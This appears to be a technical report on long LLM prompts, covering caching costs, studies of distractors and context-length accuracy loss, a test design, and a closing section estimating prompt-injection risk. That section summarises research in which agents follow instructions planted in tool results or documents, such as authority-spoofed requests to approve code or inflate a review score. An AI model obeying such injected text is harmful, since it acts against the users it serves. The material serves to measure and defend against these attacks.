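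It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra has a step. In October, OpenAI's price list had separate columns for short and long contexts. By late November those columns had disappeared, even for GPT-6 Astra, but nothing in the new list indicated that the 272,000-token rule had ended. An OpenAI help page still lists long context among the things that may cost extra in ChatGPT Work and Codex. It is therefore safer to budget for the step. One test request of 273,000 tokens, with caching off and a one-word answer, would show whether it applies, since the request should cost about $2.18 at a flat rate and $4.37 with the step.

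Gemini 4 appears to have a flat rate. As a general rule, Google Cloud charges long-context rates for all of a request's tokens, input and output, when the prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. It lists such rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro but not for any Gemini 4 model. Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), a developer platform's guide, also lists the same price for Gemini 4 Argon at any prompt length.

### When a cache write pays for itself

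A cache write costs more than ordinary input, and the provider keeps the stored text for a limited time. Let w be the write rate and r the read rate, both as multiples of the ordinary input rate. Writing a passage once and reading it k times before it expires costs w + k·r, while sending it uncached all k + 1 times costs 1 + k. Caching is therefore cheaper when k exceeds (w − 1)/(1 − r).

| Provider and lifetime | Write rate (multiple of input rate) | Reads needed to save money |
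|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 5 minutes | 1.25 | 1 |
| Anthropic, 1 hour | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI, at least 30 minutes | 1.25 | 1 |
| OpenAI, at least 12 hours | 2.5 | 2 |

For the short lifetimes, the formula gives 0.26 to 0.28 reads, depending on the model. Caching therefore saves money on average if a passage has more than about a one-in-four chance of being used again. A document that the model will read only once is cheaper to leave uncached. OpenAI lets developers do this by marking where the cached part of the prompt ends. Anything after the last mark costs the ordinary input rate.

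Each read renews the short lifetimes, so an active session can keep its cache for as long as it needs. Most agents work quickly enough for this, but people are slower. If the user in the twenty-request session takes a six-minute break before the eleventh request, Anthropic's five-minute cache expires and the agent has to write 110,000 tokens again. That request then costs $1.10 instead of 12 cents, which adds 41% to the session's input bill. Paying for one-hour writes throughout would raise the bill from $2.38 to $3.58, which would be worthwhile for a user who takes two such breaks.

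The long cache lifetimes suit material that many people use occasionally. Suppose a company's staff ask GPT-6.2 Astra about a 100,000-token manual once an hour, twelve times in total. Without caching, the manual costs $9.60. With the 30-minute lifetime, it could cost as much as $12.00, because the cache might expire before each request and need a new write every time. This is a worst case, since OpenAI may keep an entry for longer than the minimum. With the 12-hour lifetime, the manual costs $2.44, but reading the cache does not restart the 12 hours. A developer can also combine the two lifetimes in one request, caching the manual at the top for twelve hours and the conversation below it for thirty minutes.

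On some models, Google charges for storing a cache instead of adding a surcharge for writing it. Storing a million tokens in Gemini 3.1 Pro's cache costs $4.50 an hour. For prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, each read saves $1.80 per million tokens over resending the text, so caching saves money if the text is read at least three times an hour. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, storage costs $0.50 an hour per million tokens and each read saves about $0.68, so one read an hour is enough. Google Cloud will also start charging 1.25 times the input rate for cache writes on Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen from 12 January 2027.

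### Cache misses

The calculations so far assume that every request finds its stored text. On OpenAI's service, cached text is stored on individual machines, so a request that reaches a different machine can't use it. This can happen when traffic exceeds about 15 requests a minute. *Prompt caching returns cached_tokens=0 intermittently*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes intermittent cache misses despite an unchanged opening and the same cache key.

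Cache misses are expensive in long sessions. In the twenty-request example, the repeated part of a prompt averages 100,000 tokens, so a miss adds about 98 cents on Fable 5.2. Anyone budgeting for a long-running agent should therefore measure the share of cache reads in real traffic. OpenAI has offered a dashboard for this since August 2026.

Putting a date or a user's name near the top of the prompt can also prevent caching, so such details belong at the end. With GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI places the text of the request's top-level instructions field after the conversation, where the cache does not cover it, and charges the full input rate for it on every request. Over twenty requests, 2,000 tokens of instructions cost 32 cents in that field and about 3.5 cents as the first message of the conversation.

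### Output, reasoning and other charges

On most of the models above, an output token costs five times as much as an uncached input token. On Fable 5.2, it costs 200 times as much as a token read from the cache. If the model produces 1,000 tokens in each of the twenty requests, the output costs 80 cents. At 5,000 tokens each, it costs $4.00, which is more than all the cached input costs.

Reasoning makes the higher figure quite likely. Google's output rates cover reasoning tokens as well as the answer, and OpenAI and Anthropic also bill reasoning as output, so a one-line reply can follow thousands of tokens that the user never sees. Anthropic gives the example of an hour's coding with Opus 5.5 that uses 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens. The input costs 20 cents, the output 30 cents and the hosted session 8 cents. If 40,000 of the input tokens are cache reads, the total falls from 58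 to about 43 cents, and output makes up 70% of it. (The example leaves out the cost of writing the cache in the first place.)

Gemini 4 models can write up to a million tokens in one answer, which would cost $20 on Argon. Since 13 November 2026, Google Cloud has charged for the retrievable part of any answer over 32,000 tokens even if the request ends in a timeout.

Tools add their own charges. Anthropic and OpenAI each charge $10 per thousand web searches and bill the text of the results as input. Google Cloud gives 5,000 free queries a month, then charges $14 per thousand, but it doesn't charge for the input tokens its search supplies. Fetched documents can be much larger than search results. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is 2,500 tokens and a research paper PDF is 125,000. Writing a paper of that size to Fable 5.2's cache costs $1.25, over half the input bill for the whole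 twenty-request session.

Some options scale the whole bill up or down. Anthropic and OpenAI halve their rates for batch jobs, which return results later. Fast mode doubles the rates on Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and restricting processing to one region adds 10%.

### The fall in cache-read prices during 2026

Cached text used to cost much more. OpenAI's *Pricing*, which still listed older models in September 2026, put cache reads at 50% of the input rate for GPT-4o, 25% for GPT-4.1 and 10% for GPT-5. None of these models had a surcharge for cache writes. OpenAI introduced one with GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and kept reads at 10%.

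Cache read rates fell again within a few months. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Sol came out on 22 September at $2 for input and $0.20 for cache reads. GPT-6.1 Sol followed a week later with the same input and output rates, but its cache reads cost $0.10, or 5% of the input rate. Cache reads also cost 5% of the input rate on GPT-6.2 Astra, which *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) dates to 17 November. Its input costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra's, and its cache reads cost 60% less. Google also cut its cache reads from 10% of the input rate on its Gemini 3 models to 5% on Gemini 4. Anthropic charges 10% on most of its models, 5% on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 2.5% on Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

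With Fable 5.2's other rates unchanged, the input for the twenty-request session would cost $3.52 with reads at 10%, $2.76 at 5% and $2.38 at 2.5%. Writes would still cost $2.00 even if reads were free, so further cuts to the read rate can't save much in a session of this length.

Other prices moved in both directions. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% at the end of July. In August, it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's input price by 20% and its output price by 33%. Gemini 4 Argon's price doubled on 1 December, when a promotion ended, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's price will double on 1 January 2027. An estimate may be wrong by a factor of two a month later, so a budget should include the date of the rates it uses.

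Removing text from a session saves much less money when the text is cached. Taking 50,000 tokens out of a Fable 5.2 session saves one cent per later request with caching, compared with 40 cents without it. However, cached text still takes up space in the context window and can affect the answer.

Keeping unnecessary text out of the prompt saves more than removing it later, because writing a token to Fable 5.2's cache costs as much as reading it fifty times. If a search tool returns 25,000 tokens where 2,000 would do, the extra 23,000 cost 23 cents when they arrive and less than half a cent in each later request.

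A longer prompt is sometimes cheaper. OpenAI doesn't cache an opening shorter than 1,024 tokens, so it bills a short set of instructions at the full input rate every time. OpenAI calculates that, when cached reads cost 10% of the input rate, a developer who sends the same opening ten times saves money by expanding it to 1,024 tokens if it already has at least 221. With reads at 5%, the same formula gives a minimum of 175 tokens for ten requests and 64 for a hundred. OpenAI recommends filling the space with useful instructions or examples and checking that the model still behaves correctly.

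None of this helps with text that the model reads only once. A firm that asks Fable 5.2 one question about each of 10,000 contracts, at 50,000 tokens each, sends 500 million tokens and pays $4,000 for input, or $2,000 with batch processing. If it can find the relevant half of each contract beforehand and send only that, it pays half as much for input either way.

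## Testing whether extra text makes answers worse

Extra text can make an answer worse in several ways. The email agent, for example, needs only the landlord's message but receives forty emails. It may overlook the message. It may confuse the message with another email, such as a neighbour's note about a different inspection, and accept the wrong date. Or it may find the message but reason about it less well than in a short prompt, for instance by missing a calendar clash. Experiments can separate these errors by changing one feature of the prompt at a time. The experiments below add text that the answer doesn't need, so they don't show how extra text affects tasks that benefit from more context.

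### Early experiments

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Freda Shi and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems. The OpenAI models they tested often used the irrelevant number in the calculation. Of the problems a model could solve in their original form, it solved at most 18% consistently across all the kinds of added sentence. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped. (An injected instruction is also irrelevant text, but its author wants the model to obey it.)

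In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues tested how the position of relevant text affects accuracy. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo questions with 20 documents each, only one of which contained the answer. The model answered about 76% of questions correctly when that document came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it was in the middle. It scored 56% with no documents, so providing them didn't help on average when the answer was in the middle.

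Models have since improved in both respects. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) placed a single fact at 11 positions and found no notable difference between them. Similar-looking text still misled the models, especially in long prompts.

### Finding one planted sentence

The best-known long-context test is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which the developer Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asks a question about it. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), a paper on training models for long contexts, reports that recent models get near-perfect scores. Such a score shows little, because the needle usually repeats the question's words and nothing else in the text resembles it. The model can find the needle by matching words and then only has to copy the answer.

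*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on three tasks. The model retrieved a planted fact every time, at every length up to 28,000 tokens. When it had to pick out the most common words in the text, its score fell to 90% at 28,000 tokens. When it had to follow a variable through six assignments, it scored only about 30% at 16,000 tokens. A retrieval test alone would have missed these errors. Each score comes from only 30 trials, so even a perfect retrieval score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

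A harder version of the test removes the words that the question and the needle share. In NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, the model has to identify which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is a sentence about a character who lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model must know that the museum is in Helsinki, so the test measures general knowledge as well as the ability to find the passage.

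Chroma avoided that problem by writing needles that required no outside knowledge but resembled the question to different degrees. It used two kinds of background text, Paul Graham's essays and research papers. For each kind, Chroma wrote one question and eight needles that answered the question. It measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which compares the vectors that represent two texts and is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The needles' similarity to the question ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the essays and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the papers.

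Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 models, with 194,480 requests. It repeated each combination of needle and background text at eight lengths, changing only the amount of text around the same question and needle. In many other long-context tests, a longer file also contains more facts to combine, which makes the task itself harder.

In short prompts, the better models found even the needles that least resembled the question. As the prompts grew, accuracy fell in every experiment, and faster for the less similar needles. Chroma published these results mainly as curves, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Chroma deliberately wrote the needles on common themes of the surrounding essays and papers, so longer prompts also contained more text on the needle's subject.

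The type of surrounding text affected the results in ways that are hard to explain. In Graham's essays, needles about research papers were easier to find than needles about writing, but in the research papers, the needle's subject made little difference. All 18 models also did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the background text. Chroma has no explanation for this, and one might expect the opposite because a stray sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay. Testers who pad prompts with random sentences may therefore get better scores than they would with real documents.

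### Passages that resemble the answer

To measure distraction, Chroma took a needle that models usually found and added one or four distractors. Models had to find the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. The four distractors, all of which a careful reader can rule out, were a professor's advice, the college classmate's worst advice, a high school classmate's advice, and advice the narrator no longer believed in.

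Even one distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The drop grew with input length and depended on the distractor. In one combination of needle and background text, the distractor about a high-school classmate's advice lowered accuracy the most. Claude models were the least likely to give a false answer and often said they could not find the answer, whereas GPT models were the most likely to give a wrong answer confidently. A test that counts only correct answers does not show this difference, which matters a great deal if the answer will be used to send an email.

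Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, compared neutral and competing text of the same length. Each prompt contained a statement that assigned a four-digit code to a common noun, such as "river", and the model had to give the code. The rest of the prompt was either neutral (random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence) or competing (similar statements about nouns drawn at random from a list of 51). With neutral text, the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. With competing text, it was right only 11% to 21% of the time at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

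Nearly all of this loss came from statements that gave the same noun a different code. At 2,048 tokens, one such statement reduced the probability of the correct code to about a quarter of its value in a short prompt, and six or more reduced it to about a thirtieth. In prompts without a contradiction, the probability fell very little, and the five models tested were right 97% to 100% of the time.

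But if a prompt gives the river two codes and doesn't indicate which is right, the question no longer has one correct answer. The experiment therefore measures the effect of contradictions more than the effect of ordinary distractors. Chroma's distractors lowered accuracy even though the question still had one correct answer, but the prompts were longer and the question took more careful reading. Liu's result is a reason to remove or label outdated versions of a document. A model given three drafts of a contract cannot determine which price is valid unless the prompt contains the dates or a rule for choosing.

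### Chat histories and copying

Chroma also tested a more realistic task, answering questions about a user's past conversations. It took 306 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, and gave the models either the full history of about 113,000 tokens or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4 was given the full history and asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, it replied that the dates were missing, though both were there. Reasoning before answering improved the scores for both versions, but the models still did better with the short one.

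This comparison changes several things at once, since the full history is longer, contains some distractors and the model has to search it. The short version also assumes a perfect search, because people had marked the relevant parts beforehand. A real search tool would miss some of them, so the gap between the two versions is an upper limit on what better retrieval could gain.

Chroma sells a database for retrieving documents, and its chief executive is one of the study's three authors, Hong, Troynikov and Huber. The company benefits if readers conclude that they should retrieve less text instead of sending everything. That is a reason to look closely at the study's design, but Chroma released its code, and researchers without this interest have found similar losses.

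In the last experiment, the models had to copy a text made of one repeated word with a single different word, such as "apples" among hundreds of "apple". The texts ranged from 25 to 10,000 words, and Chroma tested seven word pairs with 1,090 variations each. All the models copied less accurately as the text grew. They placed the odd word correctly most often when it came near the beginning. Some models kept repeating the word until they reached their output limit, and others wrote words that weren't in the text. Chroma excluded refusals from the scores, which made up 2.89% of attempts for Claude Opus 4 and 2.55% for GPT-4.1.

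The copying experiment shows less about how models handle long prompts than the other experiments do, because its output grows with its input. Each new token depends partly on the model's earlier output, so one mistake can lead to more.

### Length without distractors

The experiments so far don't show whether a model still does worse in a long prompt when it has found the right passage and there are no distractors. Du, Tian and colleagues tested this with four tasks in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). One was to add up three of 50 listed numbers. The others came from common benchmarks of school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programming problems (HumanEval). The researchers split each problem into the evidence and the question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of padding between the two.

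They used four kinds of padding. The first was Graham's essays, and the second was whitespace, which carries almost no information. The third was whitespace placed before the evidence, so that the evidence stayed next to the question. The fourth was masked, so the model could not attend to it and only the gap in position remained. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of each.

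| Model and task | Score without padding | Essays | Whitespace in between | Whitespace before the evidence | Masked padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, sums | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programs | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |
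| Mistral-7B, sums | 68.0% | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 | −34.0 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 70.6% | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 | −15.1 |
| Mistral-7B, multiple choice | 54.1% | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 | −11.8 |
| Mistral-7B, programs | 34.8% | −34.8 | −11.0 | −9.8 | −7.9 |

In a separate request, the researchers asked the model to recite the problem word for word, to check whether it could find the evidence. Llama recited 97% of the multiple-choice problems exactly, with or without 30,000 tokens of essays, but adding the essays lowered its accuracy on them by 24.2 points. This result is the clearest evidence that extra text can make answers worse even when the model can find what it needs. On the sums, exact recitation fell by 17 points, so failure to find the numbers may explain part of the drop in accuracy. The check shows only that the model can find the evidence when told to recite it. The model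 may not have used the evidence as carefully when it went straight to the answer.

Small differences in the table mean little, because the researchers ran each experiment once. Mistral's mathematics score without padding was 70.6% in one experiment and 64.2% in another.

Larger commercial models lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o scored 7 points lower on mathematics, 3.1 on programs and 1 on multiple choice, and it still got every sum right. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on mathematics and lost 3.9 on multiple choice. The results for Claude are less reliable because the published table has identical figures for two different tasks.

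### Whether the padding was neutral

Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts performance. Liu's experiments cast doubt on part of this, because neither whitespace nor masking was a neutral way to lengthen a prompt. On the secret-code task, masking 32,000 tokens of neutral filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, but leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. Masking creates a long gap in the position numbers, which a model never encounters in training.

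Whitespace filler had a similar problem. Without filler, the same model scored 59.1% on multiple-choice questions. With about 4,000 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% when the filler was neutral text, 53.9% when it was masked, and 36.0% when it was whitespace. Thousands of blank characters in a row are rare in ordinary documents, so a model may handle them badly for reasons mostly unrelated to length.

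However, when Liu repeated the masking experiment on multiple-choice questions with two other models, they lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. Liu did not test visible neutral text on such questions beyond about 4,000 tokens, and most of the models had 3 billion weights or fewer. Neutral text seems to barely affect a model's ability to find a fact at these lengths. It is still uncertain how much length alone harms reasoning, but the loss is probably much smaller in large models than in Llama-3.1-8B.

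### Why longer prompts might do harm

One explanation is attention dilution. In each attention operation, the weights given to all earlier tokens add up to one, so every added token takes a share. If the token that matters scores *g* higher than each of *N* neutral tokens, its share is 1 / (1 + *N*·e^(−*g*)). If *g* is 12 and there are 32,000 neutral tokens, the important token gets 84% of the attention. Adding a single rival with the same score reduces this to 46%. With a million neutral tokens and no rival, the share is 14%. So one rival can reduce the share more than tens of thousands of neutral tokens do, but enough neutral text also reduces it sharply unless the model learns to separate the scores more widely.

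Liu measured the share of attention that eight attention heads gave to the evidence in 126,473 trials. A formula based on this share accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, depending on the model, while one based on prompt length accounted for only 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the answers barely got worse until the share fell to about 0.35, and then they worsened quickly. Low attention to the evidence was correlated with wrong answers, but Liu didn't change the attention directly to see whether the answers changed, so the claim that low attention causes wrong answers remains untested.

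Diluted attention can't explain why answers get worse with masked padding, since masked tokens receive no attention. Du and colleagues suggest that training is responsible. Most training texts are short, so a model gets little practice in connecting passages that are far apart.

Distance between the evidence and the question can't fully explain the losses when whitespace comes before the evidence. Llama and Mistral represent position by the distance between tokens, and in this arrangement the evidence is as close to the question as in a short prompt. The whitespace itself must cause the losses here, either by taking attention or by making the prompt unlike anything in training. So each explanation is probably right in some cases. Both also suggest that better training can reduce the losses, which is consistent with the large differences between models with similar context windows.

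### Reciting the evidence first

Du and colleagues tested a simple remedy. In one request, the model copies out the passages relevant to the question. In the next, it answers the question with only those passages in its context.

This remedy raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7% on mathematics problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays. Part of the gain is unrelated to length, because the remedy also raised the score on unpadded problems, from 70.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4o gained less. On a set of questions from the RULER benchmark that require combining documents, its score rose by 2.0 points at 4,000 tokens, 4.0 points at 32,000 (from 68.4% to 72.4%) and 2.2 points at 128,000. A remedy for length should help more in longer prompts, but the gain at 128,000 tokens was about the same as at 4,000, so removing distractors or working in two steps may explain much of GPT-4o's improvement.

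The remedy is cheap if the relevant passages are short. With Claude Fable 5.2, reciting 1,000 tokens costs 4 cents and reading them again in the second request costs less than 1 cent, while reading a 50,000-token prompt without caching costs 40 cents. Writing out the passages also takes time. The second request contains only the passages the model copied in the first, so if the model overlooks the landlord's email or copies the neighbour's, it cannot correct the mistake. The method therefore suits models that find the evidence but use it badly, and it can do harm when finding the evidence is the main difficulty.

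### Where the newest models stand

Developers now mostly report harder tests than finding a single planted sentence, most commonly MRCR v2. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of long-context results, explains that this test places several similar requests and their responses in a long conversation, then asks the model to reproduce a particular response. In the eight-needle version, for example, a model might have to repeat the fifth of eight poems about the same subject. This tests whether the model can find the right text despite similar distractions, but it needs little reasoning. The score measures how closely the model's text matches the right response, so it is not exactly a percentage of correct answers.

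The table combines results from OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra with a list from the coding platform CodingFleet for the earlier models.

| Model | 128,000–256,000 tokens | 256,000–512,000 | 512,000–1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | – | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | – | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 91.5% | 73.8% |
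| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100.0% | 96.3% |

During 2026, the best score in this table near a million tokens rose from about a third to almost perfect. GPT-6 Astra now finds the right item among eight similar ones with few errors at any length it accepts. The older models in the table also had windows of about a million tokens, but they could not use the second half reliably for this task. Many applications still run on such models because the models are cheaper or because nobody has updated the applications.

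Models still lose more accuracy with long prompts on tests that require several steps. In GraphWalks, the prompt is a long list of connections between points in a network. In the harder version, the model starts from one point and must follow the connections outwards, step by step. The developer site Agentpedia reports the results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On the harder version, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. On the easier version, which asks only which points lead directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens.

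Length alone doesn't explain the fall from 91.1 to 79.4. Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks prompt describes a larger network, which makes the task harder. The gap between the two versions at a million tokens is more informative, since it suggests that models now have more difficulty following several steps than finding the relevant lines.

These scores are also close to the best case. OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any level of reasoning effort, and Anthropic's GraphWalks results are averages of five trials at maximum effort, according to the reference site jc-aiwiki. A user who chooses low effort to save time or money may get worse results.

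The figures come from versions slightly older than the current ones. GPT-6.2 Astra has replaced GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.2 has replaced Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the Mythos 5 scores are a reasonable guide to Fable 5, but a newer version could score higher or lower. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first on an index of nine tests, but the index includes neither MRCR nor GraphWalks, so the ranking doesn't show how the model would score on them. The Gemini 3.1 Pro score is likewise weak evidence about Gemini 4, and a result for a small open model such as Qwen3-8B is weak evidence about the largest models.

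Anthropic also says Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks. Its window is a million tokens, so this must refer to an agent that works through several windows and keeps notes, rather than reading everything at once.

The accuracy loss that several similar items caused in 2025 tests has therefore almost disappeared in at least one leading model, and the loss on tasks with many steps has shrunk but persists. The benchmarks don't show how much accuracy current models lose to length alone, because they don't compare neutral text with competing text at the same length. Anyone who relies on a model's answers would need to measure that loss on their own task.

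### A test for one's own task

Public benchmarks use artificial needles and networks. A test with real questions takes a few days to prepare and is more useful because it shows whether the extra text in this application makes answers worse. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) provides a good design to follow. It varies the length from 10,000 to a million characters, puts the evidence at four depths, sometimes adds a statement that contradicts common knowledge, and requires the model to cite its evidence. The procedure below adapts this design and adds the neutral filler that Liu recommends.

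1. Collect at least 100 real questions whose answers a person has checked, and mark the passages that each answer depends on.
2. Write a short prompt for each question that contains only those passages. The score on these prompts is the baseline.
3. Add neutral filler to bring the prompts to two or three lengths that occur in actual use, such as 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000 tokens. Ordinary documents on unrelated subjects are better than whitespace or shuffled sentences.
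4. Make a second set with the same lengths but with realistic distractors, such as old drafts, similar emails or the other results of the same search. Remove anything that would make a second answer correct.
5. Put the needed passages near the beginning in a third of the questions, in the middle in another third and near the end in the rest. Keep the position of each question the same for both kinds of filler.
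6. Ask for a short quotation from the supporting passage along with each answer. Do this for the short prompts too, since quoting the evidence may itself improve the answer.
7. Run each prompt about three times, in random order, with the model version and reasoning effort that the application uses.

Three comparisons then separate the causes:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
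| Short prompt and neutral filler | The effect of length, including any failure to find the passage in unrelated text |
| Neutral filler and distractors at the same length | The effect of similar text |
| Distractors with and without an extra copy of the passage beside the question | The part of the loss that comes from not finding the passage |

The quotations help explain individual errors. An answer with no relevant quotation suggests that the model didn't find the passage. A quotation from a distractor shows what misled the model, and a correct quotation followed by a wrong answer suggests a reasoning error. The tester should count "I can't find this" separately from wrong answers, because an application can often handle that response by searching again.

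A language model can grade the answers if someone checks a sample by hand. Chroma used GPT-4.1 to grade answers to its chat questions after finding that its grades matched human judgement more than 99% of the time.

With 100 questions, three lengths and two kinds of filler, one run uses 52 million input tokens. At the batch rate for Fable 5.2, the input costs $208 per run, or $624 for three runs. Putting the same filler at the top of every prompt would allow caching and reduce the cost, but the needed passages would then always come at the end, and the result would depend on a single piece of filler.

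### How many questions to use

A score from 100 questions is a rough estimate. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For a score of 50% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 points, so the interval extends about 10 points either way. For a score of 80%, it extends about 8 points. The formula becomes unreliable close to 0% or 100%. A model that gets all 100 questions right could still have a true error rate of about 3%.

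Chance can therefore produce differences that look important. There are similar irregularities in published scores. In CodingFleet's list, GPT-5.5 scored 83.1% on MRCR with prompts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and 87.5% with prompts of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, although the longer prompts are presumably no easier.

Using the same questions at every length makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose a model answers 85 of 100 questions correctly in short prompts and 77 in long ones. If these were two different sets of questions, the 8-point difference would have a confidence interval of about 11 points either way, which includes zero. With the same questions, only those whose result changes contribute to the difference. If *b* questions were right in the short prompt and wrong in the long one, and *c* went the other way, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of questions,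 and its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

If *b* is 10 and *c* is 2, the standard error is 3.4 points, and the interval for the loss runs from about 1 to 15 points. The loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain. By an exact version of McNemar's test, the probability that chance alone would split 12 changed results at least as unevenly as 10 to 2 is about 4%. If *b* were 20 and *c* were 12, the difference would still be 8 points, but the interval would be about 11 points either way and the test would be inconclusive.

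Detecting small losses takes many more questions. If about 12% of results change between the two lengths, a test needs about 370 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point loss, and about 2,300 to have the same chance of detecting a 2-point loss. Repeated runs average out the model's random variation on each question, but they can't replace additional questions, because three runs of 100 questions still cover only 100 cases. The tester should average the three results for each question before comparing lengths, and use any remaining budget for new questions.

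If extra text had no effect, ten independent comparisons would still have about a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the 5% level. It is therefore best to choose the main comparison before the test, such as the usual prompt length with realistic distractors against the short prompt, and treat the others as clues. If 100 questions are split among three positions, each position has only about 33, too few to compare positions with each other. Testing the effect of position requires running every question at every position.

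## How length affects injected instructions and refusals

The distractors in the previous section could give a model the wrong facts, but an injected instruction can change its task, for example from accepting an inspection date to forwarding the inbox to a stranger. More text gives such instructions more chances to get in, which a short calculation can estimate. Length may also change how often the model obeys an instruction already in its context, but only experiments can show this.

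### How many injections get in

As an invented example, suppose one document in 1,000 contains an injected instruction, and the model follows such an instruction 20% of the time. The chance that any given document leads to a successful injection is then 0.001 × 0.2, or 0.02%. If the documents are independent, the chance that at least one injection succeeds is 1 − (1 − *c*·*s*)^*n*, where *c* is the share of documents that contain an injection, *s* is the success rate of each injection and *n* is the number of documents.

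| Documents in the context | Chance of at least one injection | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 40 (the emails in the landlord example) | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 500 | 39% | 9.5% |

While the risk is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of documents that outsiders could have written. Going from 10 such documents to 500 makes a compromise about 48 times as likely. Even if the model followed every injection instead of one in five, the risk would grow at most fivefold.

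Contaminated documents often arrive together, for instance in ten emails from one sender, which breaks the independence assumption. If they always came in groups of ten, the risk with 500 documents would fall to about 4.4%, because the same number of injections would be concentrated in fewer requests. But an attacker who targets one person, or who writes a page to match a common search, can make *c* far higher than one in 1,000 for the people affected.

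Injection successes are also correlated, since the same model reads all the injections. If the model obeyed either all or none of the injections in a given request, the risk with 500 documents would be 7.9%. In the formula, each injection also has only one chance to succeed, but an agent could act on it at any later step.

An agent may also finish before it reaches the contaminated document. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, placed an injection in the result of one of an agent's first five tool calls and tested each position on the same 20 small tasks with GPT-4o-mini. The attack succeeded in 60% of runs at the first call, 20% at the second, 10% at the third and none after that. Most of the fall came from agents that stopped early. When the injection was in the second result, 13 of the 20 runs ended before the agent reached it. The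 tasks needed only three calls.

Among the runs in which the agent read the injection, it followed it in 12 of 18 at the first call, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. These numbers are too small to show whether the agent is less likely to follow later injections. In the exposure calculation, *n* should be the number of outside documents the agent actually reads, which may be far fewer than it could open.

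### Injections in long documents

Most tests of prompt injection use prompts of a few hundred tokens at most. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark built from documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. Its four tasks are reviewing a research paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a code change, and summarising an email thread. Each task has 100 synthetic cases written by GPT-5. The benchmark also includes real documents, such as rejected conference papers and emails from the Enron archive. The attacker wants a high score for the paper, a "qualified" verdict on the candidate, approval of the code, or a link in the email summary.

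The main tests covered GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and six small open models. They used six simple attacks. Five come from earlier research, including one that combines the other four. The sixth, authority spoofing, presents the instruction as a message from someone in charge, such as a conference organiser or a senior engineer. The table shows how often the attacks achieved the attacker's goal on the synthetic cases.

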